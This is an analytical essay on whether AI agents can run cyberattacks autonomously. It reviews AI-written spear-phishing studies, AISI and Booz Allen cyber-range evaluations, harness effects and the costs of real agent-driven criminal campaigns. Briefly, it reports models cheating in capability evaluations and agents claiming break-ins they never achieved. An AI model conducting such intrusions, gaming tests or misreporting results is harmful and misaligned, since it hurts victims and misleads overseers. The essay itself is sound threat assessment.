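AISI's platform was probably easier to learn than the networks Atkinson describes. Its engineers define it in code, so there is a written description of how it should work, which a ten-year-old corporate network seldom has. AISI had also told the agent what to look for. The staging copy held no real data, so the test didn't measure whether the agent would recognise valuable files among thousands of dull ones.

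### Learning about people

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of AI's ability to research individuals. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, they sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only a person's email address, their software searched the web for it and passed the first five pages to small open-weight models, which wrote a profile of the person and then an email based on it. A security researcher also wrote emails by hand to 100 employees, with the same information and seven minutes for each person. Other employees received a generic message.

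About 10 percent of the AI-tailored emails led to a click, compared with 4 percent of the generic emails and 24 percent of the ones the researcher wrote.

AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among similar employees, which is a clear improvement but smaller than the researchers' conclusion that it almost triples the rate. Their comparison overstates the effect because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and these people clicked less in general. The factor of 1.7 comes from comparing the tailored emails with generic ones sent to 600 employees who did have public information, about 6 percent of whom clicked.

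More information about a person did not make the emails work better. Employees with short or medium profiles clicked on about 12 percent of the tailored emails, while those with the longest profiles clicked on about 6 percent, hardly more than on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, so fewer specific details reached the email. People with a large public presence may also be warier. The human author did much better with the same kind of material, so the useful facts were there, but the models failed to judge which ones mattered, a problem similar to the one with ARTEMIS and TinyPilot.

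The 10 percent figure could be higher under other conditions. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate.

A smaller study found no gap between AI and people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reported that 54 percent of recipients clicked on emails from a fully automated system and 54 percent on those from human experts, compared with 12 percent in a control group. The system's profiles were accurate in 88 percent of cases. But the study had 101 participants in four groups, or about 25 in each, so it could easily have missed a gap as large as the 14 points that the university experiment found.

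The inaccurate profiles may matter more than their number suggests. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that a model had written with increasing amounts of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each of the three increases in detail raised the odds that people said they would open the link by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from the least detailed emails to the most. Participants commented that details which fitted their work made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made them suspicious. They had supplied the details themselves and knew the emails were fake. The survey therefore suggests that accurate details help an attacker, but it does not show whether an AI could have found them.

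Suspicion hurts attackers most when they have chosen a specific target, because a single employee who reports an odd email can alert the whole organisation.

### Ten thousand websites and one bank

An attacker who wants to deface any of 10,000 websites can manage with a scanner and an exploit, but one who wants to alter payments at a named bank has to learn about that bank in particular.

| What the attacker must know | Any of 10,000 websites | One named bank | Has an AI learned this about a real or realistic target? |
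|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems matter | Any that run the vulnerable software | Those that create, approve and send payments | Shown for vulnerable software; only argued for business importance |
| Who holds access | Nobody in particular, since the exploit gives access | The staff who enter payments and the staff who approve them | Partly shown, by public profiles of staff and by AISI's agent |
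| What normal activity looks like | Irrelevant | Usual amounts, hours and recipients | Only argued |
| What would achieve the goal | Replacing a page | A change that nobody questions until the money has gone | Only argued |

Even excellent scanning helps the second attacker only with the first row.

Human thieves have needed a long time to learn all of this. In February 2016, hackers whom US prosecutors later linked to North Korea sent 35 payment orders worth almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, after about a year in its network. They sent the orders on a Thursday night, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, and the money went to the Philippines ahead of a public holiday there. Most of the orders still failed, and a spelling mistake stopped one transfer, but the thieves kept $81 million.

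An AI might shorten that year considerably. Given the bank's payment records, a model could probably work out the usual amounts and hours within minutes. It might not be able to predict which unusual payment a particular clerk would query, because that depends on things the clerk may never have written down. No published test has measured whether an agent can do anything like this, so people who are confident either way are extrapolating.

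An attacker can also research the target by hand. A person could study the bank for six months and give the agent what they learned, and the attack could still count as autonomous. The operation against Thailand's finance ministry looks like a partial example. Someone who counts such attacks should expect the chosen-target milestone sooner than someone who thinks the AI must do the research itself. However, an attacker who has to prepare like this for every victim can't attack many.

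## Whether finding bugs and running operations improve together

Many of the most startling AI results of 2026 concern finding and exploiting flaws. People who expect autonomous operations soon often take these results as a sign that AI will become able to carry out the rest of the kill chain. But an agent with a working exploit for the accounting firm's portal still has to cross the network, work out which machine holds the tax records and get them out. A month in which AI finds thousands of new flaws is a reason to expect autonomous operations sooner only if progress at finding bugs also brings progress at these later steps; otherwise, it mainly means more work for software vendors.

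### One skill or two

According to the one-skill hypothesis, finding bugs and running operations depend on the same general ability. Someone looking for a flaw has to read an unfamiliar program, guess how it might fail, test the guess, and try something else if it was wrong. An intruder does much the same with an unfamiliar network. A model that improves at this kind of reasoning should therefore improve at both tasks, even if nobody trains it to run intrusions.

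Under the two-skill hypothesis, bug finding improves faster than running operations because a computer can check, often within seconds, whether a candidate exploit takes control of a test machine. A developer can therefore train a model on huge numbers of automatically marked attempts, and an attacker can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Operations give slower and vaguer feedback. If an agent uses a stolen password on a Sunday, it may learn that this was too soon only on Tuesday, when the firm changes every password, and it can't restore the network and try again. Operations require judgement, patience and organisation, which are hard to mark automatically.

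The weakest part of the two-skill hypothesis is its claim that operations give little feedback. An agent can tell whether a password worked and whether it now controls the domain administrator account. Developers can also reset a cyber range after each attempt, so they can use it for training as well as testing. Staying unnoticed for weeks and judging what is worth stealing are hard to score automatically, so the hypothesis is more plausible for those parts than for the technical steps of moving through a network.

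### What an operation needs besides exploits

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military cyber forces, argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that exploits get too much attention. He says an operation also needs people, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that makes them all work together. He considers people the most important. Besides hackers, a military unit employs analysts who understand the target, linguists who can read what the unit steals, administrators who keep its own systems running, and lawyers. Its infrastructure includes the servers from which it runs attacks and the test networks on which it rehearses them.

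If Smeets is right, a glut of exploits mostly helps attackers who already have everything else an operation needs. A gang with an exploit for the accounting firm's portal still needs a server to receive the tax records and someone who can tell a finished tax return from a draft.

AI agents may be able to supply other items on this list besides exploits, though. A model can read stolen documents in most languages, so it replaces the linguist and perhaps some of the analysts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a rough organisation, in which one agent sent out assignments and others divided them up. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so they did not have to supply their own infrastructure. The operator of exploit_agent had to set up a server for it. But a person can rent servers and collect tools before the start order without making the operation less autonomous.

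Smeets was also writing about states, which pursue particular targets for political reasons and worry about the consequences. A criminal who will rob any firm with a weak portal doesn't need the lawyers or most of the analysts. Smeets's account is therefore a better reason to predict a late date for the chosen-target milestone than for the weak-target one.

### Why recovery matters more than accuracy

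Operations are also harder than single tasks because they take many steps and errors compound. In a 32-step attack, for example, one failed step could make the whole attack fail.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 95%, with one clean retry of each failed step | 92% |

If the agent can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.9975³², or about 92 percent. An agent that gets one step in twenty wrong but can retry is therefore much more likely to finish than one that gets one step in a hundred wrong and has no retries.

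This calculation holds only if the agent notices that the step failed, the failure broke nothing and alerted no one, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes mistook useless passwords for working ones, and an agent that makes this mistake won't retry.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* based much of its caution on agents' inability to carry out long attacks reliably. It reported that they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where the operation stood, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also lost track of its operation when its harness lost passwords and notes during long sessions.

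Ziegler, replying for XBOW, has a point that the Safety Report looked at general-purpose AI. A harness built for hacking can store the state of the operation outside the model's memory and use a separate program to check whether each step worked, which deals with two of the three failures. But XBOW sells such a system, and finding and proving a flaw in a web application usually takes far fewer dependent steps than taking over a company's network. XBOW's record is good evidence that agents can work unattended, but much weaker evidence that they can recover repeatedly over a long intrusion.

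### Progress on simulated company networks

AISI measured long attacks directly in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. AISI built a route into each range for the models to find, gave them network access at the start, and had nobody defend the network.

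AISI limited how many tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each model could use. The number of tokens is a rough measure of computing. With 10 million tokens on the company network, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

Models also got further when they had more tokens to use. Each tenfold increase added a roughly constant number of steps, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, where Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. An attacker can buy this improvement without any expertise. The extra tokens probably help partly by allowing retries, which have no other downside on a network that nobody is monitoring. AISI had already found that recent models can benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow, so tests with ordinary limits may understate what the models can do.

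| Model | Company network, 32 steps | Industrial network, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 steps on average | The latest models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed 6 of 10 attempts | Completed 3 of 10 attempts |
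| GPT-5.5 | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Not given |

In April, the first version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the company network. Its seven failed attempts ended after about 18 steps on average, so the typical failure came well into the attack. AISI noted that on the industrial network the model got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure there is weak evidence of whether it understood industrial machinery.

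AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the newer version's results in May. Each version had only ten attempts at the company network, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial network, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved.

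If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing the whole attack in three of ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 96.3 percent per step, and six of ten to about 98.4 percent. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate of the whole attack.

The steps take very different amounts of time, so the number completed can overstate how much of the work a model has done. The best attempt in the original study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole network. The last ten steps would therefore take the expert about eight hours, or an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the earlier ones.

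From April onwards, AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to complete this network, up from 14. AISI's April post did not explain the change, and the network has 32 steps in both accounts. AISI does not claim to have timed anyone completing it, so the new figure looks like a revised judgement about difficulty. The revision doesn't affect how many attempts succeeded, but it does matter when comparing the network with shorter tasks.

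AISI also tests single skills, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a compiled program does, in tasks that take an expert up to 12 hours. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then exceeded what the test could measure. It completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. Even with forty times as many tokens, it failed on the company network four times in ten.

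That gap seems to favour the two-skill hypothesis, but the length of the task may explain some of it. If the network takes an expert 20 hours, it is much longer than any task in the single-skill tests, so even a very capable agent would have more chances to go wrong. If it takes 14 hours, length explains less of the gap, and the failures are better evidence that sustaining an operation is hard in itself.

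Open-weight models show a similar gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on single-skill tasks, but on the company network it matched only one released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro also lagged further behind on the network than on single-skill tasks.

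A model that stalled may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan. AISI said it could not tell which from how far the models got, and it treated the ranges as weaker evidence than the single-skill tasks because it had so few ranges. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July summary, so a raw count of completed tasks may include some that a model completed in ways the testers did not intend.

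### A network with no planted route

By December these ranges were out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder range, in which AISI did not plant a way in. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate Windows domains for office work, administration and research, a dedicated machine for sensitive administrative work, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection software.

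AISI told the models to gain administrator control of the research domain and told them nothing else.

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row make a low success rate very unlikely, though they don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

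The result is hard to reconcile with the Safety Report's description of agents that lose track and can't recover. The typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days and still reached its goal. The AISI report describes the models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned on different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen that behaviour on its earlier ranges.

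It is also the best evidence for the one-skill hypothesis, because on this network finding flaws was part of running the operation. An intruder can get through a weak network with known techniques, so the hard part is keeping the attack on course. If there is no obvious way through, the intruder has to do original research during the attack, and a model that is good at research has an advantage at every step. As models get better at finding bugs, they may therefore improve more against hardened networks than against neglected ones, where finding bugs was never the main difficulty.

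The jump from no successes to complete success within one generation of models also shows that a lag can be misleading. Suppose a single general skill improves so that an agent's success rate per step rises from 90 to 99.5 percent. Hardly anyone would notice the change on a one-step task, but the success rate on a 32-step operation would rise from 3 to 85 percent. Operations would seem to trail far behind bug finding and then suddenly catch up, although only one skill had improved. The gap that AISI found in the spring is therefore weaker evidence for two separate skills than it seems.

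AISI's setup helped the models in several ways. A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but effectively started with a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had also turned off one of Windows's protections for stored credentials because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked patches from September onwards. Nobody watched the alerts, so a 15-hour attack was no more likely to be caught than a 15-minute one.

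The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. That may have made the test harder in some respects, since intruders often get in through old systems and careless users. The only objective was administrator control, so the test did not cover deciding which research was worth stealing or keeping access for a month.

GPT-5.6 Sol may not have been as far behind as its score suggests. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The company that tested the same generations of OpenAI's models on separate sets of tasks found a smaller difference between them.

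### Two scores for the same models

That company, Irregular, specialises in testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closest to testing the two hypotheses directly, because it compares how much one model improved on its predecessor at finding flaws with how much it improved at running operations.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
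| Multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The challenges on real systems, which have no planted flaws, require the model either to discover a new vulnerability or to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. The multi-stage operations test planning, adaptation and recovery from failure. Scores on both kinds of test more than doubled, as the one-skill hypothesis predicts.

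Evasion did not improve at all, though it should have if one general skill drove everything an attacker does. This result fits the narrower version of the two-skill hypothesis, that agents lag in the parts of an operation that are hardest to score automatically. It also fits the finding that current AI operators are noisy.

This comparison covers only two models, both from OpenAI, which worked with Irregular on the evaluation. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on both kinds of task, which would have raised both scores without either skill improving the other. Irregular also rated the challenges by expected difficulty, but the ratings were unreliable for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 17 percent of the "hard" challenges and 14 percent of the "easy" ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty category, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully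 hardened targets.

The defence contractor Booz Allen has scored far more models on both skills. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which it published in September, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, the average of two scores out of 100. For the vulnerability score, a model has to find flaws in two compiled programs without seeing the source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw, and the other is a large, widely used software library with a real flaw that nobody had reported. For the attack score, a model has to get as far as it can through a Windows company network, with a stolen employee password in some runs and without one in others. Booz Allen based the attack score on the actions recorded in the network's logs and ignored the model's own account of them.

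| Model | Vulnerability score | Attack score | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the domain |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the domain |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Control of the domain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Obtaining credentials |
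| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | Lateral movement |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 29 | 36 | Foothold |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | Lateral movement |
| Eight other models | 0 | 9 to 34 | Obtaining credentials, at most |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It ranges from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and is negative if one score falls as the other rises. Across all 18 models, these two scores have a correlation of about 0.87, which looks like strong support for the one-skill hypothesis.

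Much of that correlation comes from the extremes. Without Mythos, which is far ahead on both measures, it falls to 0.76. Also excluding the eight models that scored zero on vulnerabilities lowers it to 0.30 among the remaining nine. Kimi K3 scored almost twice as high as Muse Spark 1.1 at finding vulnerabilities, but Muse Spark got much further through the network.

Nine models are too few to establish that the relationship is weak. A true correlation between about −0.45 and 0.80 could plausibly produce the measured 0.30. Leaving out one more model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lowers the measured correlation to roughly zero. The table is good evidence that very strong models beat very weak ones at both tasks, which few people doubted. It is little help in predicting how well a moderately good bug finder will run an attack. It also covers only one point in time, whereas the two hypotheses differ on what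 happens as models improve.

The index has since gone through several revisions, and a Booz Allen addendum replaces some of the original rankings. The October update (Booz Allen, 2026) covers 30 models and gives evidence both for and against the two skills improving together. Claude Opus 5 improved on both, taking first place with the best vulnerability score so far and control of the test network in every attempt. But the best attack score of any Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 in under two months, when GLM-5.3-Flash joined the index, while American models kept a clear lead at finding vulnerabilities. Chinese developers evidently closed much of the gap in attacks without closing the gap in bug finding.

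Booz Allen's September report also contradicts itself. It says models of all kinds scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. It says all nine leading models tested through their developers' services scored zero on the genuine flaw, but then says Anthropic's best models identified it and Mythos exploited it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that these last two statements appear in the same paragraph with no explanation. It's therefore hard to say what a zero in the table means, and the correlations that depend on the zeros deserve the least trust.

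The report also counts only one model as able to complete the kill chain, although the table shows four that gained control of the domain. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sensibly suggests that a model gets full marks only if it succeeds reliably, and that the other three succeeded only occasionally. Sanabria also assumes that nobody was trying to stop the attacks. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but the sensors it describes were there to record what the models did, and it mentions no one responding.

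Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, and its report urges the government to develop AI for both attack and defence. According to The Next Web, the company released the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. Booz Allen therefore has a reason to make the threat sound large, but that doesn't obviously favour either hypothesis about the two scores.

### What a harness can add

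Booz Allen tested the models with as little supporting software as possible, to measure the models themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with a vulnerability score of 0 and an attack score of 27. When Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos.

Sonnet 5 found no flaws in Booz Allen's test, but it could apparently still run an operation almost as well as the model that found the most. It needed no extra training, and the harness supplied some of what Smeets calls tools and organisation. This is a serious problem for the view that AI will run operations only after it gets better at finding bugs.

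The report gives no score for the combination, though, and does not describe the harness or the number of attempts. If the harness contained ready-made attack methods for networks like this one, much of the skill came from the people who wrote it. If it only kept notes and reminded the model of its goal, the result is far more impressive. An attacker may not care, because either kind of harness would let them avoid making decisions during the attack. But ready-made methods would probably help less on an unusual network.

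Other evidence makes a large effect believable. In the Stanford-led test on a university network, GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in the weakest harness, although the harnesses probably differed in computing use as well as quality.

Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with a good harness, but it suspects that fully capable combinations already exist. If they do, its forecast that most models will complete the kill chain within six months is easier to believe. The harness result still gives people who accept the two-skill hypothesis a reason to expect autonomous attacks sooner, because even if operations are a separate skill, engineers can write a better harness in weeks, without waiting for the next model.

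### More patches than attacks

Outside the laboratory, bug discovery increased first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. AI models reached real systems during tests that summer, and in most of those incidents they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

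By early November, Linux developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, but experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Google did count more exploited flaws, but only about seven more a month than in 2025, while vendors were disclosing thousands more.

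On November 24 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, many of them run with agentic attack frameworks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools provided no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

A surge in discovered flaws did not quickly produce a surge in attacks, and the attacks that did increase relied on old flaws. Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers don't need new vulnerabilities while years-old ones still work, and that they avoid extra work unless forced. This supports Smeets's view that exploits are rarely what attackers lack.

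It is weaker evidence about what the models can do. Defenders found many of the new flaws, often with models that criminals could not yet use, and patched them. Attackers may also need some months to turn a new capability into a working business, so the records may not yet show the effect of this year's discoveries.

News that AI has found another thousand flaws should therefore hardly change anyone's forecast date for attacks on weak targets, where old flaws are plentiful. It is better evidence about attacks on a chosen, hardened target, because an agent may have to find its own way in, as the models did on Zero Energy. For the campaign milestone, forecasters would learn much more from a test in which an agent had to keep an operation going for several weeks than from either kind of score. The attacks in these tests lasted hours or days, and the agents could stop as soon as they had control.

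## Whether unattended attacks pay

An attack can be possible but unprofitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research paper, points out that someone who knows your dog's name may occasionally get into your bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Likewise, if using an AI agent to rob the accounting firm costs more than it brings in, few criminals will bother, however well the agent does it. The campaign milestone depends most on profitability, because a criminal will leave agents running for months only if they earn more than they cost.

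### The profit on one attempt

For a criminal, the expected profit on one attempt is:

expected profit = (chance of success × value of the prize) − (computing + access + infrastructure) − expected loss from being caught

Computing is the cost of running the model. Access is what the attacker pays to reach a model or a victim, such as the price of a password bought from another criminal. Infrastructure includes the server that receives the stolen files. The expected loss from being caught is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that would result.

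AISI's tests give a realistic price for the computing. Each run of 100 million tokens in its test of a 32-step attack on a company network cost about $85 (roughly £65) with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If an attempt at that price succeeds 1 percent of the time, the attacker spends an average of $8,500 (£6,500) on computing for each success. To make a profit, the attacker must earn more than that from the average success, plus enough to cover any other costs.

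The 1 percent is only an assumption. Neither of those models completed the network in AISI's tests, even though nobody was defending it. A stronger model can cost far less per success even if each attempt costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 on AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, and succeeded every time.

The loss from being caught can easily exceed the cost of computing. Martin Zugec of Bitdefender points out in The Hacker News that an agent that enters a decoy server can expose infrastructure that took months to build. If that infrastructure is worth $20,000 and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the risk adds an average of $200 to the cost of each attempt. The table shows the average prize at which an attacker breaks even. Its first column uses the price of a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model in AISI's comparison.

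| Chance of success | $1.19 per attempt | $85 per attempt | $85 plus a $200 expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,190 | $85,000 | $285,000 |
| 1% | $119 | $8,500 | $28,500 |
| 10% | $12 | $850 | $2,850 |
| 50% | $2 | $170 | $570 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro also made much less progress through the network than the Opus models, so an attacker who switched to it would probably move up and to the left in the table.

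The formula leaves out the attacker's one-time costs, such as building a harness. A $50,000 harness would add $500 to the cost of each of 100 attempts, but only $5 to each of 10,000. Attackers had this reason to make many attempts long before they had AI.

### Attacks on everyone and attacks on one person

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that attackers' costs explain why most people escape harm online despite neglecting basic precautions. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he distinguished scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim.

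An attacker with $1,000 might send a generic fake email to a million people, or send 20 emails that each took $50 of labor to research and write. To match the mass mailing, the 20 emails must earn 50,000 times as much per recipient. Herley concluded that targeted attackers have to go after people who are worth far more than average, and must be able to identify them. Everyone else mostly receives mass-produced attacks.

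Attackers have trouble telling who is worth attacking. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, considers a case where one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, his figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is only about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

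Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would remove the labour cost on which Herley's argument rests. (Carlini was also the first author of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.) Until then, an attacker could attack many victims in the same way or tailor attacks to a few. A model that reads and adapts to whatever it finds could tailor attacks to many victims. It could find flaws in obscure software that no human attacker would bother to study, and work out what each victim would pay to protect.

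The researchers tried both. For the first, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. With so few users per extension, an attacker would need to make at least nine cents from every user to recover the $90. The researchers also had to check all 54 reports by hand, so some of the labour shifted from finding flaws to checking them.

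For the second, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and asked it who each employee was writing to. It correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, perhaps $20 to $50 per employee. Although that is a low price for reading all of someone's emails, it is a lot to spend on one possible blackmail victim.

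Carlini and colleagues accepted that such attacks were still too expensive to use widely. They expected prices to fall, and noted that GPT-4o mini was already 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords in email.

Falling prices would also shrink Herley's selection problem. If each attempt costs $1,000 in labour and each success brings in $20,000, an attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. If an agent does the same work for $4, one success in 5,000 is enough. The trait used to pick targets then has to be only twice as common among profitable victims as among others, which is true of many traits.

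### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

Real cost figures became available in October 2026 from a criminal campaign. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge had found about two dozen exposed copies of CAIRN, the agent framework mentioned earlier, and could watch the criminals using them. The busiest was a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents had been attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan since September 25. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the agents' tokens cost about $5,000.

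Each attempt costs about $4 and roughly 8 percent succeed, so each success costs about $50. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois says that having agents work around the clock at a fraction of the cost of human attackers "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

The campaign supports Carlini and colleagues' argument about the cost of breaking in. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions for all 1,200 sites, but the agents adapted to each one, and a successful intrusion typically took them about 23 hours. At one large company, they found no flaw in the main application, so they searched for related systems and found a subtle flaw in a control panel. A human would have charged a lot for this work, which in Herley's terms is the kind of per-victim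 effort that doesn't scale.

This case is also better evidence of unattended criminal break-ins than exploit_agent, because Fagerland saw the agents at work and Reuters reviewed the records. Several victims acknowledged incidents. AI agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, so the true number of break-ins could be lower than 100, but even if half the reported break-ins were false, each real one would have cost only $100.

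The $50 is a cost, and nobody has published what the hacker earned. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had entered a standalone site that held only product support information. Deere, which makes farm machinery, had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive data. If most of the 100 targets were like these two, the hacker may have lost money.

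There is less evidence that criminals tailor their demands to each victim, as Carlini and colleagues also predicted. The criminal in Anthropic's 2025 report had Claude work out how much money to ask for. But the AI-driven thefts with the clearest takings involve goods whose value any criminal would recognise. In September the Israeli security company Gambit described a series of agent-driven attacks that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records.

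So Herley's account still describes fairly well how these criminals choose victims, since they go after whichever sites prove weak. But it describes the work they do on each victim much less well than it did in 2010.

### Whether the old methods are already good enough

Sceptics can accept these figures and still doubt that attackers have much to gain from full autonomy. Criminals already get into plenty of companies using stolen passwords and known flaws. A simple script can try a known flaw on a million sites for almost nothing, whereas an agent costs $4 a site.

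In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, Sabin (2026) gives the usual reply that agents can overwhelm defences without new methods if they "speed-run the ones humans already use". The six-hour credential theft that Google described in September fits this argument well.

The value of speed depends on how much human time it saves. Gambit also studied Aur0ra, a group of Russian-speaking extortionists who typed commands to an AI coding agent as they broke into seven organisations. Many commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that the AI made them 30 to 50 percent faster, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. At most, a group that used to rob ten companies a month could rob 15.

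The agents that Fagerland watched worked on a different scale. A hundred successful intrusions at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours, more than a full working year for one person, and the agents fitted them into about three weeks, along with some 1,100 failures. (An expert might have needed far fewer hours per site, so this isn't a measure of how much labour they replaced.)

The sceptics are right about sites that a script can break into, where an agent only adds cost. Autonomy pays on sites that take slightly more thought than a script can handle but hold too little to justify a person's time. Zugec expects criminals to move on to these sites. He writes that if an attack costs $5, a $500 ransom is an excellent return, although no human hacker would spend a day on it. Small firms that had been too poor to be worth attacking would then become targets.

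### What a human supervisor is worth

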